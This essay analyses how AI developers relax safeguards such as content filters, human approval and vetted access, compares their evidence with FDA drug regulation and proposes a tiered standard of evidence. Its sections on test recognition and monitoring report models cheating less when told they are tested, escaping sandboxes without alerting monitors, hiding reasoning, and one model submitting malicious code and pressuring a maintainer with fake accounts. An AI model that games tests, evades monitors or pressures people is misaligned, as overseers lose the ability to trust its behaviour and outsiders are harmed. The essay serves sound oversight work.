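Human approval is another safeguard that a company or regulator can relax in stages. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so it cannot prescribe isotretinoin capsules.

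For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions with no serious errors would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors at about 3%, and 500 would lower it to about 0.6%.

Those limits may be good enough for mild skin treatments, where most mistakes can be corrected, but they would be far too loose for a drug that causes birth defects. They also hold only if the reviewing doctors notice every error and later patients resemble the first 500. Later patients could differ if the service spreads to people with more complicated medical histories.

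Utah's schedule is the clearest of these relaxations because it set out, before the first prescription, when each check would weaken. A complete schedule would also specify how many errors would delay the next stage or bring back earlier checks, since a patient count measures only how much evidence there is, not whether it is favourable.

The cases compare as follows:

| Case | What changed | Reason given | Published evidence | Outside check | Monitoring afterwards |
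|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 biology, August 2026 | Filter allows more everyday biology and medicine | Too many harmless requests blocked | About 85% fewer fallbacks; no rate of missed harmful requests | Experts commented on the rules | General data retention and user feedback |
| Fable 5 return, July 2026 | Suspension ended, with a tighter filter | Reported technique blocked; export controls lifted | Over 99% of attempts with that technique blocked; weaker models matched the demonstration | CAISI tested old and new safeguards | Reports of jailbreaks; information shared with the government |
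| Fable 5.1 cybersecurity, September 2026 | Users may look for flaws in source code | Help for defenders; fewer false positives | Tests of both harmful and harmless requests | Three outside testing firms | Data retention, with exceptions for some businesses |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Mental health restrictions to be relaxed; adult content planned | Serious problems reduced; restrictions annoyed other users | Prevalence estimates and model tests, 13 days after the announcement | Clinicians recruited by OpenAI rated answers | More safety tests for future models |
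| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated instructions returned | None; xAI called it an accident | An explanation after the event | None reported by xAI | Function disabled after about 16 hours |
| Vetted access to Mythos, 2026 | Selected restrictions lifted for approved users | Legitimate work needs blocked abilities | Tests of the model's abilities, not of harm by vetted users | US government involved in the biology programme | 30-day retention by default, with exceptions |
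| Utah acne pilot, October 2026 | Doctors' approval phased out | Prescriptions without a doctor's visit | A schedule based on patient numbers | State approval | Doctors review a weekly sample |

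## Where evidence about AI differs from evidence about drugs

For most of these changes, the AI companies published tests of a model or a filter, whereas the FDA mainly studied patients. The companies could have published more, but part of the difference comes from the technology. Clozapine is the same molecule it was in 1989, and news of a rule change doesn't alter its effect on white blood cells. An AI developer loosens restrictions on a product that keeps changing, and some users look for ways to abuse it. The developer can also collect some kinds of evidence that drug regulators can't.

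### Attackers adapt to a looser rule

Past rates of harmful requests probably understate the rates after a company loosens a filter, because people who expected a refusal may try again and anyone who finds a technique that works may share it. Drugs that people abuse raise a similar problem, but most drug injuries are unintended.

A developer can try to estimate a safeguard's effect without relying on past rates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures a safeguard by how much it delays an attacker. Its example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm. Testers record how long they need to get a set of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. The developer adds that time to the time the project would take with an unrestricted model, then asks experts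 how many attackers would persist that long.

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unrestricted model. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the project takes 80. A looser filter that adds only 30 days cuts this to 50. If 5% of attackers would persist for 80 days and 15% for 50, loosening the filter triples the number who get all their answers, although it only halves the delay.

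The model's weakest assumption for this purpose is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. If news of the change also doubles the number of people who try, six times as many get their answers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest being cautious, which here means assuming that attempts will rise. The developer also needs testers who know exactly what it has loosened. It should count harmful requests again some weeks after the change, once attackers have had time to hear about it.

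### A model may last only a few months

Evidence about a drug can build up for decades, but evidence about an AI model's safeguards may be out of date within months. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Sometimes the newer model is safer. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, says that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, a roughly 40-fold improvement. But Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5 on harmful requests in some settings. A developer can't use tests of an old model to justify loosening a restriction on a new one unless it checks that the results still hold.

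*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave and checking the prediction after release, which needs fairly few resources. The researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders count how often misbehaviour appears in the new answers, and after the release the same graders check real conversations. The researchers made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 and applied the method in hindsight to earlier GPT-5 releases. Across several releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

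For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than a forecast that nothing would change, which was closer for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replays also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the company can't expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, including the gravest kinds of misuse.

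A developer could use the same method to compare an old and a new restriction on the same conversations, but those conversations would come from people who expected the old restriction. Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users asked caused less error than flaws in the simulation did, but they studied the release of a new model. A new permission may change users' requests much more than a new model does.

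Because models are replaced quickly, one could also object that a drug-style procedure would keep excessive restrictions in place. The FDA may take 180 days to decide on a major change, about twice the time between the release of Fable 5 and that of its successor. A developer might replace each model before it finished gathering the evidence, and each new model would inherit restrictions that nobody had had time to challenge.

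A new model does not need a completely new study, because much of the evidence outlasts the old model, including the written rules about what to block, the collection of test requests, the known attack techniques and the estimate of how many harmful cases reviewers miss. A developer can often rerun those tests on a new model within days. Under the FDA's system, restrictions stay in place mainly because they continue by default if nobody acts. A developer could follow the agency's practice of giving written reasons and publishing figures without adopting that default, for example by giving new reasons for every restriction it carries over to a new model. Decisions about the most serious dangers would still take longer, and much of the harm from the delay would fall on legitimate biologists.

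### Protections that depend on one another

Suppose a model has two filters, and each misses 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful requests get past both, and removing one filter raises this twentyfold, to 5%. If both filters miss the same requests, 5% already get through and removing one changes nothing. Each filter's miss rate is the same in both cases, so the developer has to measure how often both miss the same request.

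One protection may also supply information to another. In the system that Clymer and colleagues imagine, classifiers log suspicious requests, and the developer uses those logs to decide which accounts to ban. It also retrains its models on the jailbreaks that the classifiers identify. Without the classifiers, the developer would still have a policy of banning attackers but would find fewer of them. This is another reason to attack the whole remaining system with the safeguard switched off, since testing each layer separately could miss the connection.

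AISI learned in July 2026 how much can depend on the remaining safeguards when others are removed. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. It is unclear from these runs how many of the actions the missing safeguards would have stopped, but without them, the limits on the test environment mattered far more. AISI (2026) has since strengthened those limits, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

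### Millions of users, and people who never used the system

A drug usually spreads one prescription at a time. About 148,000 Americans took clozapine in 2023, whereas ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A change that seriously harms one user in a million will probably harm nobody in a group of 148,000, but it will harm about 800 people if ChatGPT's developer applies it to everyone. Releasing it to only 1% of users would reduce that to about 8.

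Having many users also makes harm easier to measure. One per cent of ChatGPT's users is 8 million people, almost 200 times as many as the FDA had in its review of the asthma trials. This is a strong reason to loosen a safeguard in stages, and it weakens any excuse for not measuring the results. However, a small rollout doesn't limit every kind of harm in proportion, because a single attacker in the 1% could injure thousands of people.

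The people harmed by AI misuse may never have used the system. A patient who takes clozapine accepts a risk in return for treatment, but the software maintainer in AISI's test got nothing in return and hadn't agreed to take part. Some drugs also harm others, as isotretinoin does when it causes birth defects, but with AI misuse, harm to others is the normal case. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a change is safe. A developer's logs may contain the attacker's request but nothing about the victim, so the developer also needs outside reports, such as those from security firms, hospitals or the police. It should also report the benefit to users and the harm to others separately, because a single average can hide severe injuries to a few people who had no say behind a small convenience for millions.

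### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. In 96% of runs in AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. AISI presents the wider results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the American level within months.

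A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, and evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt told it that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. The same line hardly changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single test environment.

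OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

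A safety test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and improvements between models can be hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic replayed the July incident, but the two organisations disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). By Anthropic's scoring, recognising a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the choices better or worse.

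A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most when the safeguard restricts the model's own conduct, such as a rule that an AI agent needs a person's approval before it makes a payment. Suppose a company wants to drop that rule because the agent made no improper payments in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of improper payments is 0.3%. If the agent suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 runs remain, and the limit rises to 7.5%. At that rate of suspicion, the company would need 25,000 runs to get 1,000 without it. This calculation is strict, since many of the other 960 runs probably reflect the agent's normal behaviour. But the company can't tell which ones, and a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

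Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. A developer could reply, citing Hsu and Arnesen, that tests make models look worse than they are. That reply is reasonable if the developer has records of the same model doing better at similar tasks in real use.

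A company that stops asking people for approval will often rely on a second AI system to monitor the first, and AISI's results also weaken the case for doing so. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), AISI told models to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

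Reading a model's reasoning helps, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra, writing no working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could solve only six-minute problems this way. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide.

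More realistic tests can reduce the problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of traditional tests. For its coding agents, OpenAI used another model to imitate the files and websites the agent would use, and a further model did no better than chance at telling these replays from real sessions. A company could also let the agent mark the payments it would have made without asking, while a person still decides on every one. The company can also run each test with and without a line saying that it is a test. If the results differed greatly, as they did for Fable 5.2, the company would have a good reason to keep the restriction until it understood why.

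Ordinary content filters are much less affected, because a developer can test them on recorded requests, which give them the same text they would receive in real use.

### What AI developers can measure more easily

Developers can often read the exact exchange in which a safeguard succeeded or failed, whereas the clozapine manufacturers rarely knew what had happened to patients with reported harm. A developer with full logs therefore has no comparable excuse for leaving out how many harmful requests its filter missed in a test or a reviewed sample. But the logs have gaps, which may not be random. Williams and colleagues had to leave out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' products. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders usually can't see private conversations. They can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but in OpenAI's comparison the resulting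 forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

A developer can also run a filter in shadow mode, where it records what it would block without blocking it. Before a change, the old filter keeps blocking while the new one runs in shadow mode. If the old filter blocks 50,000 requests a week and the new one would block 20,000 of them, reviewers can concentrate on the 30,000 that the change would let through. After the change, the old filter can run in shadow mode, so the developer, unlike the FDA with clozapine, can drop the restriction and still measure how many requests it would have stopped. But before the change, shadow mode can't record requests that people will make only once they know the rule is looser.

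Random assignment is also faster with AI. The FDA took about six years between ordering the asthma inhaler trials and changing the warning, while a developer can assign a million accounts to two versions of a filter in a day. The developer can also give both groups the same new model, which separates the effect of the looser filter from the effect of the model. The main weakness is that the groups can affect each other. If someone with the looser filter passes answers to someone with the stricter one, the difference between the groups will shrink and the trial will understate the harm.

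One objection to using the FDA as a model is that it keeps restrictions too long, and this has some merit. The agency kept clozapine's long-term blood tests compulsory for more than 20 years after its advisers recommended making them optional, and it still required mifepristone's patient form ten years after its own reviewers recommended dropping it. One reason for such delays is the lack of a comparison group without the restriction. An AI developer that can create such a group in weeks has much less reason to wait.

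Developers also have different incentives from drug regulators. A regulator may get more blame for a death after relaxing a rule than for patients who never received a drug. A developer loses customers when it blocks too much. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter within about two months. Commercial pressure is weaker when a restriction burdens only a small group, such as toxicologists, so excessive restrictions on those groups could still last for years.

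A company can restore an AI filter within hours, whereas the FDA would have to enrol every patient again to restore its clozapine safety programme. Fast reversal limits the harm a mistake can do, so less evidence is needed to relax a safeguard. Suppose wrongly dropping a safeguard is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. The developer can then drop it only if the chance that it is needed is below 5%. If fast reversal prevents nine-tenths of the harm, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the threshold rises to about 34%.

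Restoring a safeguard works only if the developer notices the harm in time. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because a novice needs months to complete a dangerous project. A developer that reacted within one month would be fast enough in that case, but far too slow if an attacker could do serious damage in a few days. Restoring the safeguard also can't remove answers that people have already saved.

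### Downloadable models

Most of these advantages disappear when a company lets people download a model. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can run it on their own computers. The company then has no logs and can't assign users to different versions. It also can't restore a safeguard, because people can keep using the old version after it publishes a stricter one. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals and skip any filter that came with it.

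A company that releases a previously hosted model for download relaxes nearly all its safeguards at once, permanently and for everyone. The evidence therefore has to be good enough on the day of release. It should come from tests of the model with its refusals removed, run by people who have tried hard to improve its dangerous abilities, since some users will do the same. A staged rollout helps little, because one person in the first group can copy the model for everybody else.

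### Safety cases for a safeguard that changes

A developer needs a way to combine all this evidence, and several AI companies have adopted the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds for misuse: an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model can't cause the harm, and a control case, in which the developer argues that its safeguards are sufficient. A control case doesn't work for a downloadable model whose users can remove the safeguards, so the developer generally has to show that the model can't cause the harm or argue that society can withstand the misuse.

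Clymer and colleagues wrote out a control case in full. Its main claim is that the model keeps the risk of large-scale harm below a chosen threshold. The claims that support it show what a developer has to reconsider when it loosens a safeguard:

| Claim in the safety case | Effect of loosening a safeguard |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk through only one known route | A new permission may open another route |
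| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask | Attackers may start asking for something else |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | Results for the old safeguard no longer count |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | The claim needs fresh evidence if the model's own conduct matters |
| The developer can correct a problem within a month | The claim still holds, unless harm can now happen faster |
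| The safeguards stay in place | The claim is false for the safeguard that changes |

The last row means that a developer can't simply cite the safety case it wrote at launch. The fourth claim has also become harder to defend. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported it partly by arguing that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. AISI's findings make that argument much weaker for the models of late 2026. Clymer and colleagues' other argument, that a model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping amateurs make a pathogen, doesn't depend on how well the model can fake good behaviour.

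Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the design stage and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company wanted to do. That danger is greater when the case is for relaxing a safeguard, because the developer usually knows which conclusion it wants before it starts writing. Outside reviewers can help if they see the evidence as well as the argument.

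A safety case can also help a developer find restrictions it doesn't need. The developer can remove a safeguard from the argument and check whether the main claim still holds. If it does, the safeguard may be unnecessary, at least for that danger. This check fails if the developer has been too cautious in the rest of the argument. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates can burden companies unnecessarily. If a developer estimates risk by multiplying five factors and doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high, and almost any restriction will look necessary. The developer should therefore calculate its best estimate as well as its cautious one, so that reviewers can see how much of the case for a restriction comes from the caution.

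## A proposed standard of evidence for developers

A safety case can bring all this evidence together, but it doesn't establish how much evidence a particular change needs or what a developer should do if the evidence is unclear. The standard proposed below is meant to settle both questions in advance. No company has adopted it, though companies already use several of its parts. Its requirements range from minimal for correcting a trivial mistake to extensive for giving more people help with dangerous viruses.

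### Three classes of change

Under the proposal, the developer sorts each relaxation by the worst harm that could plausibly follow, and by whether it could undo the change before most of that harm happened. There are three classes:

- Record and proceed: the worst plausible harm is minor, and the developer can quickly reverse the change. It writes a short record and makes the change the same day.
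- Give notice, wait, then proceed: a mistake could seriously injure someone or cost them a lot of money, but each mistake would affect only a few people, and the developer could restore the safeguard before there were many. It publishes its plan, waits 14 days and then starts with a small share of users.
- No change before outside review: a single misuse could kill or gravely injure ten or more people or do comparable damage, or the developer could not undo the change. An independent reviewer has to accept the evidence first.

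The FDA sorts changes to a drug's safety programme by their size, so a manufacturer may have to wait as long to tighten a programme as to loosen it. The classes proposed here apply only to loosening, so a developer may tighten any safeguard at once and complete the record afterwards.

The worst plausible harm matters more than the average because a filter exists to stop the few harmful requests, even if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless. A harm is plausible if an expert can describe the steps that lead to it from the newly allowed answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a similar test to decide which dangers to track. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be too high a bar for outside review, because an attack that disabled one hospital would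 fall well below it. Ten is arbitrary, but people would argue less about it than about "many".

A developer judging how quickly it can reverse a change should count from the first harmful answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, but some users had the update for about five days in total.

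The notice period gives customers who rely on a safeguard, such as schools, time to object or switch products, and gives researchers time to point out risks the developer has missed. A much longer period would take up a large part of a model's life, which may be only three months. The notice should state what will change and for whom, but not how the safeguard works. Some attackers will read the notice, but they would learn about the change on its first day anyway.

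A developer might split one large relaxation into several small ones that each need only a short record. If ten changes each raise the number of harmful requests a filter misses by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. The developer should therefore judge each change together with the others it has made to the same safeguard since the last review. The short records should also be public, so that outsiders can spot a misclassified change. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" after its April update, which it had not announced in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

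### Five changes and their classes

| Change | Worst plausible harm | Reversal | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biology filter stops blocking a fixed list of textbook questions, such as "What is protein?" | Nothing beyond what a school textbook makes possible | Within minutes | Record and proceed |
| A chatbot starts answering questions about ordinary medicine doses | A fatal overdose | Within a day, though an injury may be permanent | Notice |
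| An AI agent pays bills of up to $50 each, and $200 a day, without asking | Theft of $200 a day from a user | Immediate, and the company can refund the user | Notice |
| More laboratories get a model's help with research on dangerous viruses | An epidemic | Access can end at once, but people keep what they have learned | Outside review |
| A company lets people download a model it used to run itself | Whatever the model can do without safeguards | Impossible | Outside review |

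Allowing the textbook questions is a false-positive fix in the narrowest sense, because the developer can read every request it is about to allow. Anthropic's August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology filter was much larger. Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, and a retrained classifier can behave differently on any request, including the most dangerous ones. Under this proposal, the change would have needed outside review, which could have been quick. Reviewers would have run the old and new filters on harmful requests and jailbreaks the developer had never seen, and compared how many each missed. Even a quick review would have delayed help for students and patients, but Anthropic could meanwhile have exempted the most common harmless questions one by one.

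Users should be able to keep the approval step for payments, since the money is theirs. That makes the change easier to justify, because the people who bear the risk have agreed to it.

The reviewer should approve the rules for admitting laboratories and the maximum number that can be admitted. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends grouping such tools by risk and verifying that the users at each level are legitimate. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before admitting it to the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Once a reviewer has approved rules like these, the developer only needs to record each laboratory it adds within the maximum. Raising the maximum from 20 laboratories to 500 should require a new review, because the chance that at least one has a dishonest employee or a stolen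 account is much higher.

### The evidence file

For a change that needs notice or outside review, the developer assembles an evidence file with nine parts:

| Part | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The risk the safeguard addressed | Later staff may never have seen the danger, because the safeguard worked |
| What has changed since then | If nothing has, the developer needs to explain why its first decision was wrong |
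| Estimated harm without the safeguard, with a range | A single figure hides how uncertain the estimate is |
| The burden of keeping the safeguard | If nobody counts the burden, almost every safeguard looks worth keeping |
| The protections that remain | They will have to stop whatever the old safeguard stopped |
| Results of attacks on the exact new configuration | Tests of an earlier version may no longer apply |
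| The margin, or largest acceptable increase in harm | A developer that chooses it after seeing the results can always pass |
| The monitoring plan and rollback triggers | Removing a safeguard can also remove the record of what it stopped |
| Who decided, and who disagreed | A named person has more reason to read the other eight parts |

When a change needs only a record, a few lines covering the risk, what has changed and who made the decision are enough. Requiring more would make companies spend hours documenting minor changes, such as letting a chatbot explain what protein is.

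Companies already prepare some of this material. OpenAI's framework calls for a Safeguards Report that covers how a severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, the risk that remains and the limits of the information. The report doesn't have to cover the burden on users. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the earlier framework is still the foundation of the company's approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that OpenAI doesn't prove in advance that its safeguards will be sufficient, and relies instead on the later judgement of an internal advisory group.

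Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers only catastrophic risks, commits the company to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy changes. The company generally reports these changes in its next Risk Report. Because it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, readers may learn of a relaxation months after it happened. An evidence file would exist before the change, when an objection could still affect the decision.

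### What has changed, and what the safeguard costs

Four kinds of change can support relaxing a safeguard. The danger may have shrunk, for example because ordinary software can now find a flaw that only a powerful model could find before. The model may have changed. Another protection may have improved. Or the developer may have learned more, perhaps by reviewing thousands of blocked requests. Discovering that the original decision was a mistake also counts as new knowledge, if the developer can say what the mistake was.

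The burden is often the easiest part to measure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such classifiers raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The next version had a refusal rate of 0.05% and added about 1% to computing costs. A developer that finds a safeguard too burdensome may therefore be able to improve it instead of relaxing it, and the file should record whether anyone tried. It should also show whose harmless queries are still refused, since they may mostly be people in one profession.

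### Testing the exact new configuration

*SAGE* (2026), a proposed control system for high-impact AI, ties each authorisation to a particular model, prompt, set of tools and routing (the rules for which model handles which request). A developer also needs to know that it deployed what it tested. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors use cryptography to check that the tested and deployed models are identical.

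Testers should try to break the system with all the proposed changes in place, because changes that seem harmless individually can do damage together. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the training signal that had been limiting flattery.

*SAGE* also requires estimates of how often the remaining protections miss the same harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues add that testers should have at least as many resources as the attackers they imitate and be rewarded for success. They also want testers to keep attacking the system after release, using new methods from social media and black markets, since real attackers will use those too.

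For a medicine-dose filter, the margin can be a number of harmful requests a week. For a filter against biological weapons, nobody can count the injuries, so the margin has to apply to something testers can measure. A developer might require, for example, that skilled testers still need at least 80% as many hours as before to get past the remaining safeguards.

### Recording the decision

Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. A developer that records such objections and who raised them can learn over time whose doubts deserve more weight. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* similarly recommends unredacted minutes that show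 which challenges people raised.

The person who decides whether to relax a safeguard should not be the one who proposed the change, or someone whose bonus depends on how many people use the product. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. Both arrangements separate the decision from the product team, but company leaders also answer for revenue, which is one reason to involve outsiders when the possible harm is great.

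The developer should publish the file, except for details that would help an attacker or identify a user. Under Anthropic's policy on Risk Reports, the company discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason, which is a sensible rule here too.

### Customers and competitors

Customer complaints belong in the file as evidence of a safeguard's burden. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted their work. This shows that the safeguards burdened users and that Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen them, but not how many dangerous requests they stopped. If a developer argues that customers who leave will use a less careful company's model, which may be true, it should estimate the resulting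 harm as carefully as it made the other estimates in the file.

A rival's decision to drop a safeguard is poor evidence of safety, because the rival may have made a mistake. The capabilities of the rival's model are relevant, though, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere for about the same money and effort, answering them adds less harm. The developer should test this by giving the rival's model the same harmful tasks, with its safeguards on, instead of relying on benchmark scores or announcements.

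The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two baselines that developers use to assess a model's risk, a fixed standard from a past date and the risk already posed by available models. Suppose a type of attack happened 10 times a year before AI could help with it, and other companies' models have raised this to 30. If loosening a filter would raise it to 32, the change would add 2 attacks a year, but the total would be 22 above the original level. The developer should report both increases. The increase of 2 is the better guide to what this change would do, but the increase of 22 may mean that a series of such decisions has already gone too far.

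Both leading companies have rules for when a competitor's weaker safeguards can justify relaxing their own. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. A company could meet that last condition with very poor safeguards if its rival had none.

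Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision to proceed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, other developers' conduct was also the company's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. A developer that relaxes a safeguard partly because of a rival should say so in the file and include its tests of the rival's model.

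### Who has to make the case

| Class | Burden of proof | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Record and proceed | Anyone who wants to keep the safeguard must show that it prevents harm | The change goes ahead |
| Notice | The developer must show that any increase in harm is below the margin | The change does not start or expand |
| Outside review | The developer must convince the reviewer, with its cautious estimate as well as its best one | The safeguard stays |

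The burden of proof for relaxing a safeguard should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Wrongly blocking a textbook question is about as bad as wrongly answering it, so neither mistake needs much guarding against, and the developer can try the change and observe the results. Wrongly helping someone start an epidemic is far worse than wrongly delaying a biologist, so relaxing that safeguard requires stronger evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same principle to decisions that rely on AI and offers three responses to insufficient evidence: gathering more, narrowing the use, or not relying on the system.

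When the evidence for a change that needs notice is unclear, the best response is often to narrow the change. If the evidence on medicine doses is unclear, for example, the chatbot could answer only about medicines sold without a prescription. The developer should also set a date, perhaps three months ahead, by which an inconclusive trial must end. Without a deadline, a company could use research as a reason to leave a tenth of its users without a safeguard indefinitely.

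Anthropic's policy has good rules on the independence of outside reviewers. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and its reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation's revenue also should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic asks these reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but it makes the final decision. This proposal goes further by keeping the safeguard in place if the reviewer finds the evidence insufficient.

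The main objection is that reviewers may refuse every request, since few people will blame them if a refusal delays a treatment by two years. Reviewers should therefore have to answer within 30 days and say what further evidence would be enough. If the developer thinks the answer is unreasonable, it can ask a second reviewer, as long as it publishes both opinions. A developer could still look for a lenient second reviewer, but readers would also see the first opinion.

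### Rolling out the medicine-dose answers

The hypothetical company with the medicine-dose filter is ready for a limited rollout. Its filter blocks 200,000 requests a week, and the company will accept answering at most 10 harmful ones a week after the change. Its reviewers, who catch at least 80% of harmful requests, found none in a sample of 75,000. The new version will give the doses printed on a medicine's packet, but it will still refuse to give lethal doses and still offer help to anyone who mentions self-harm.

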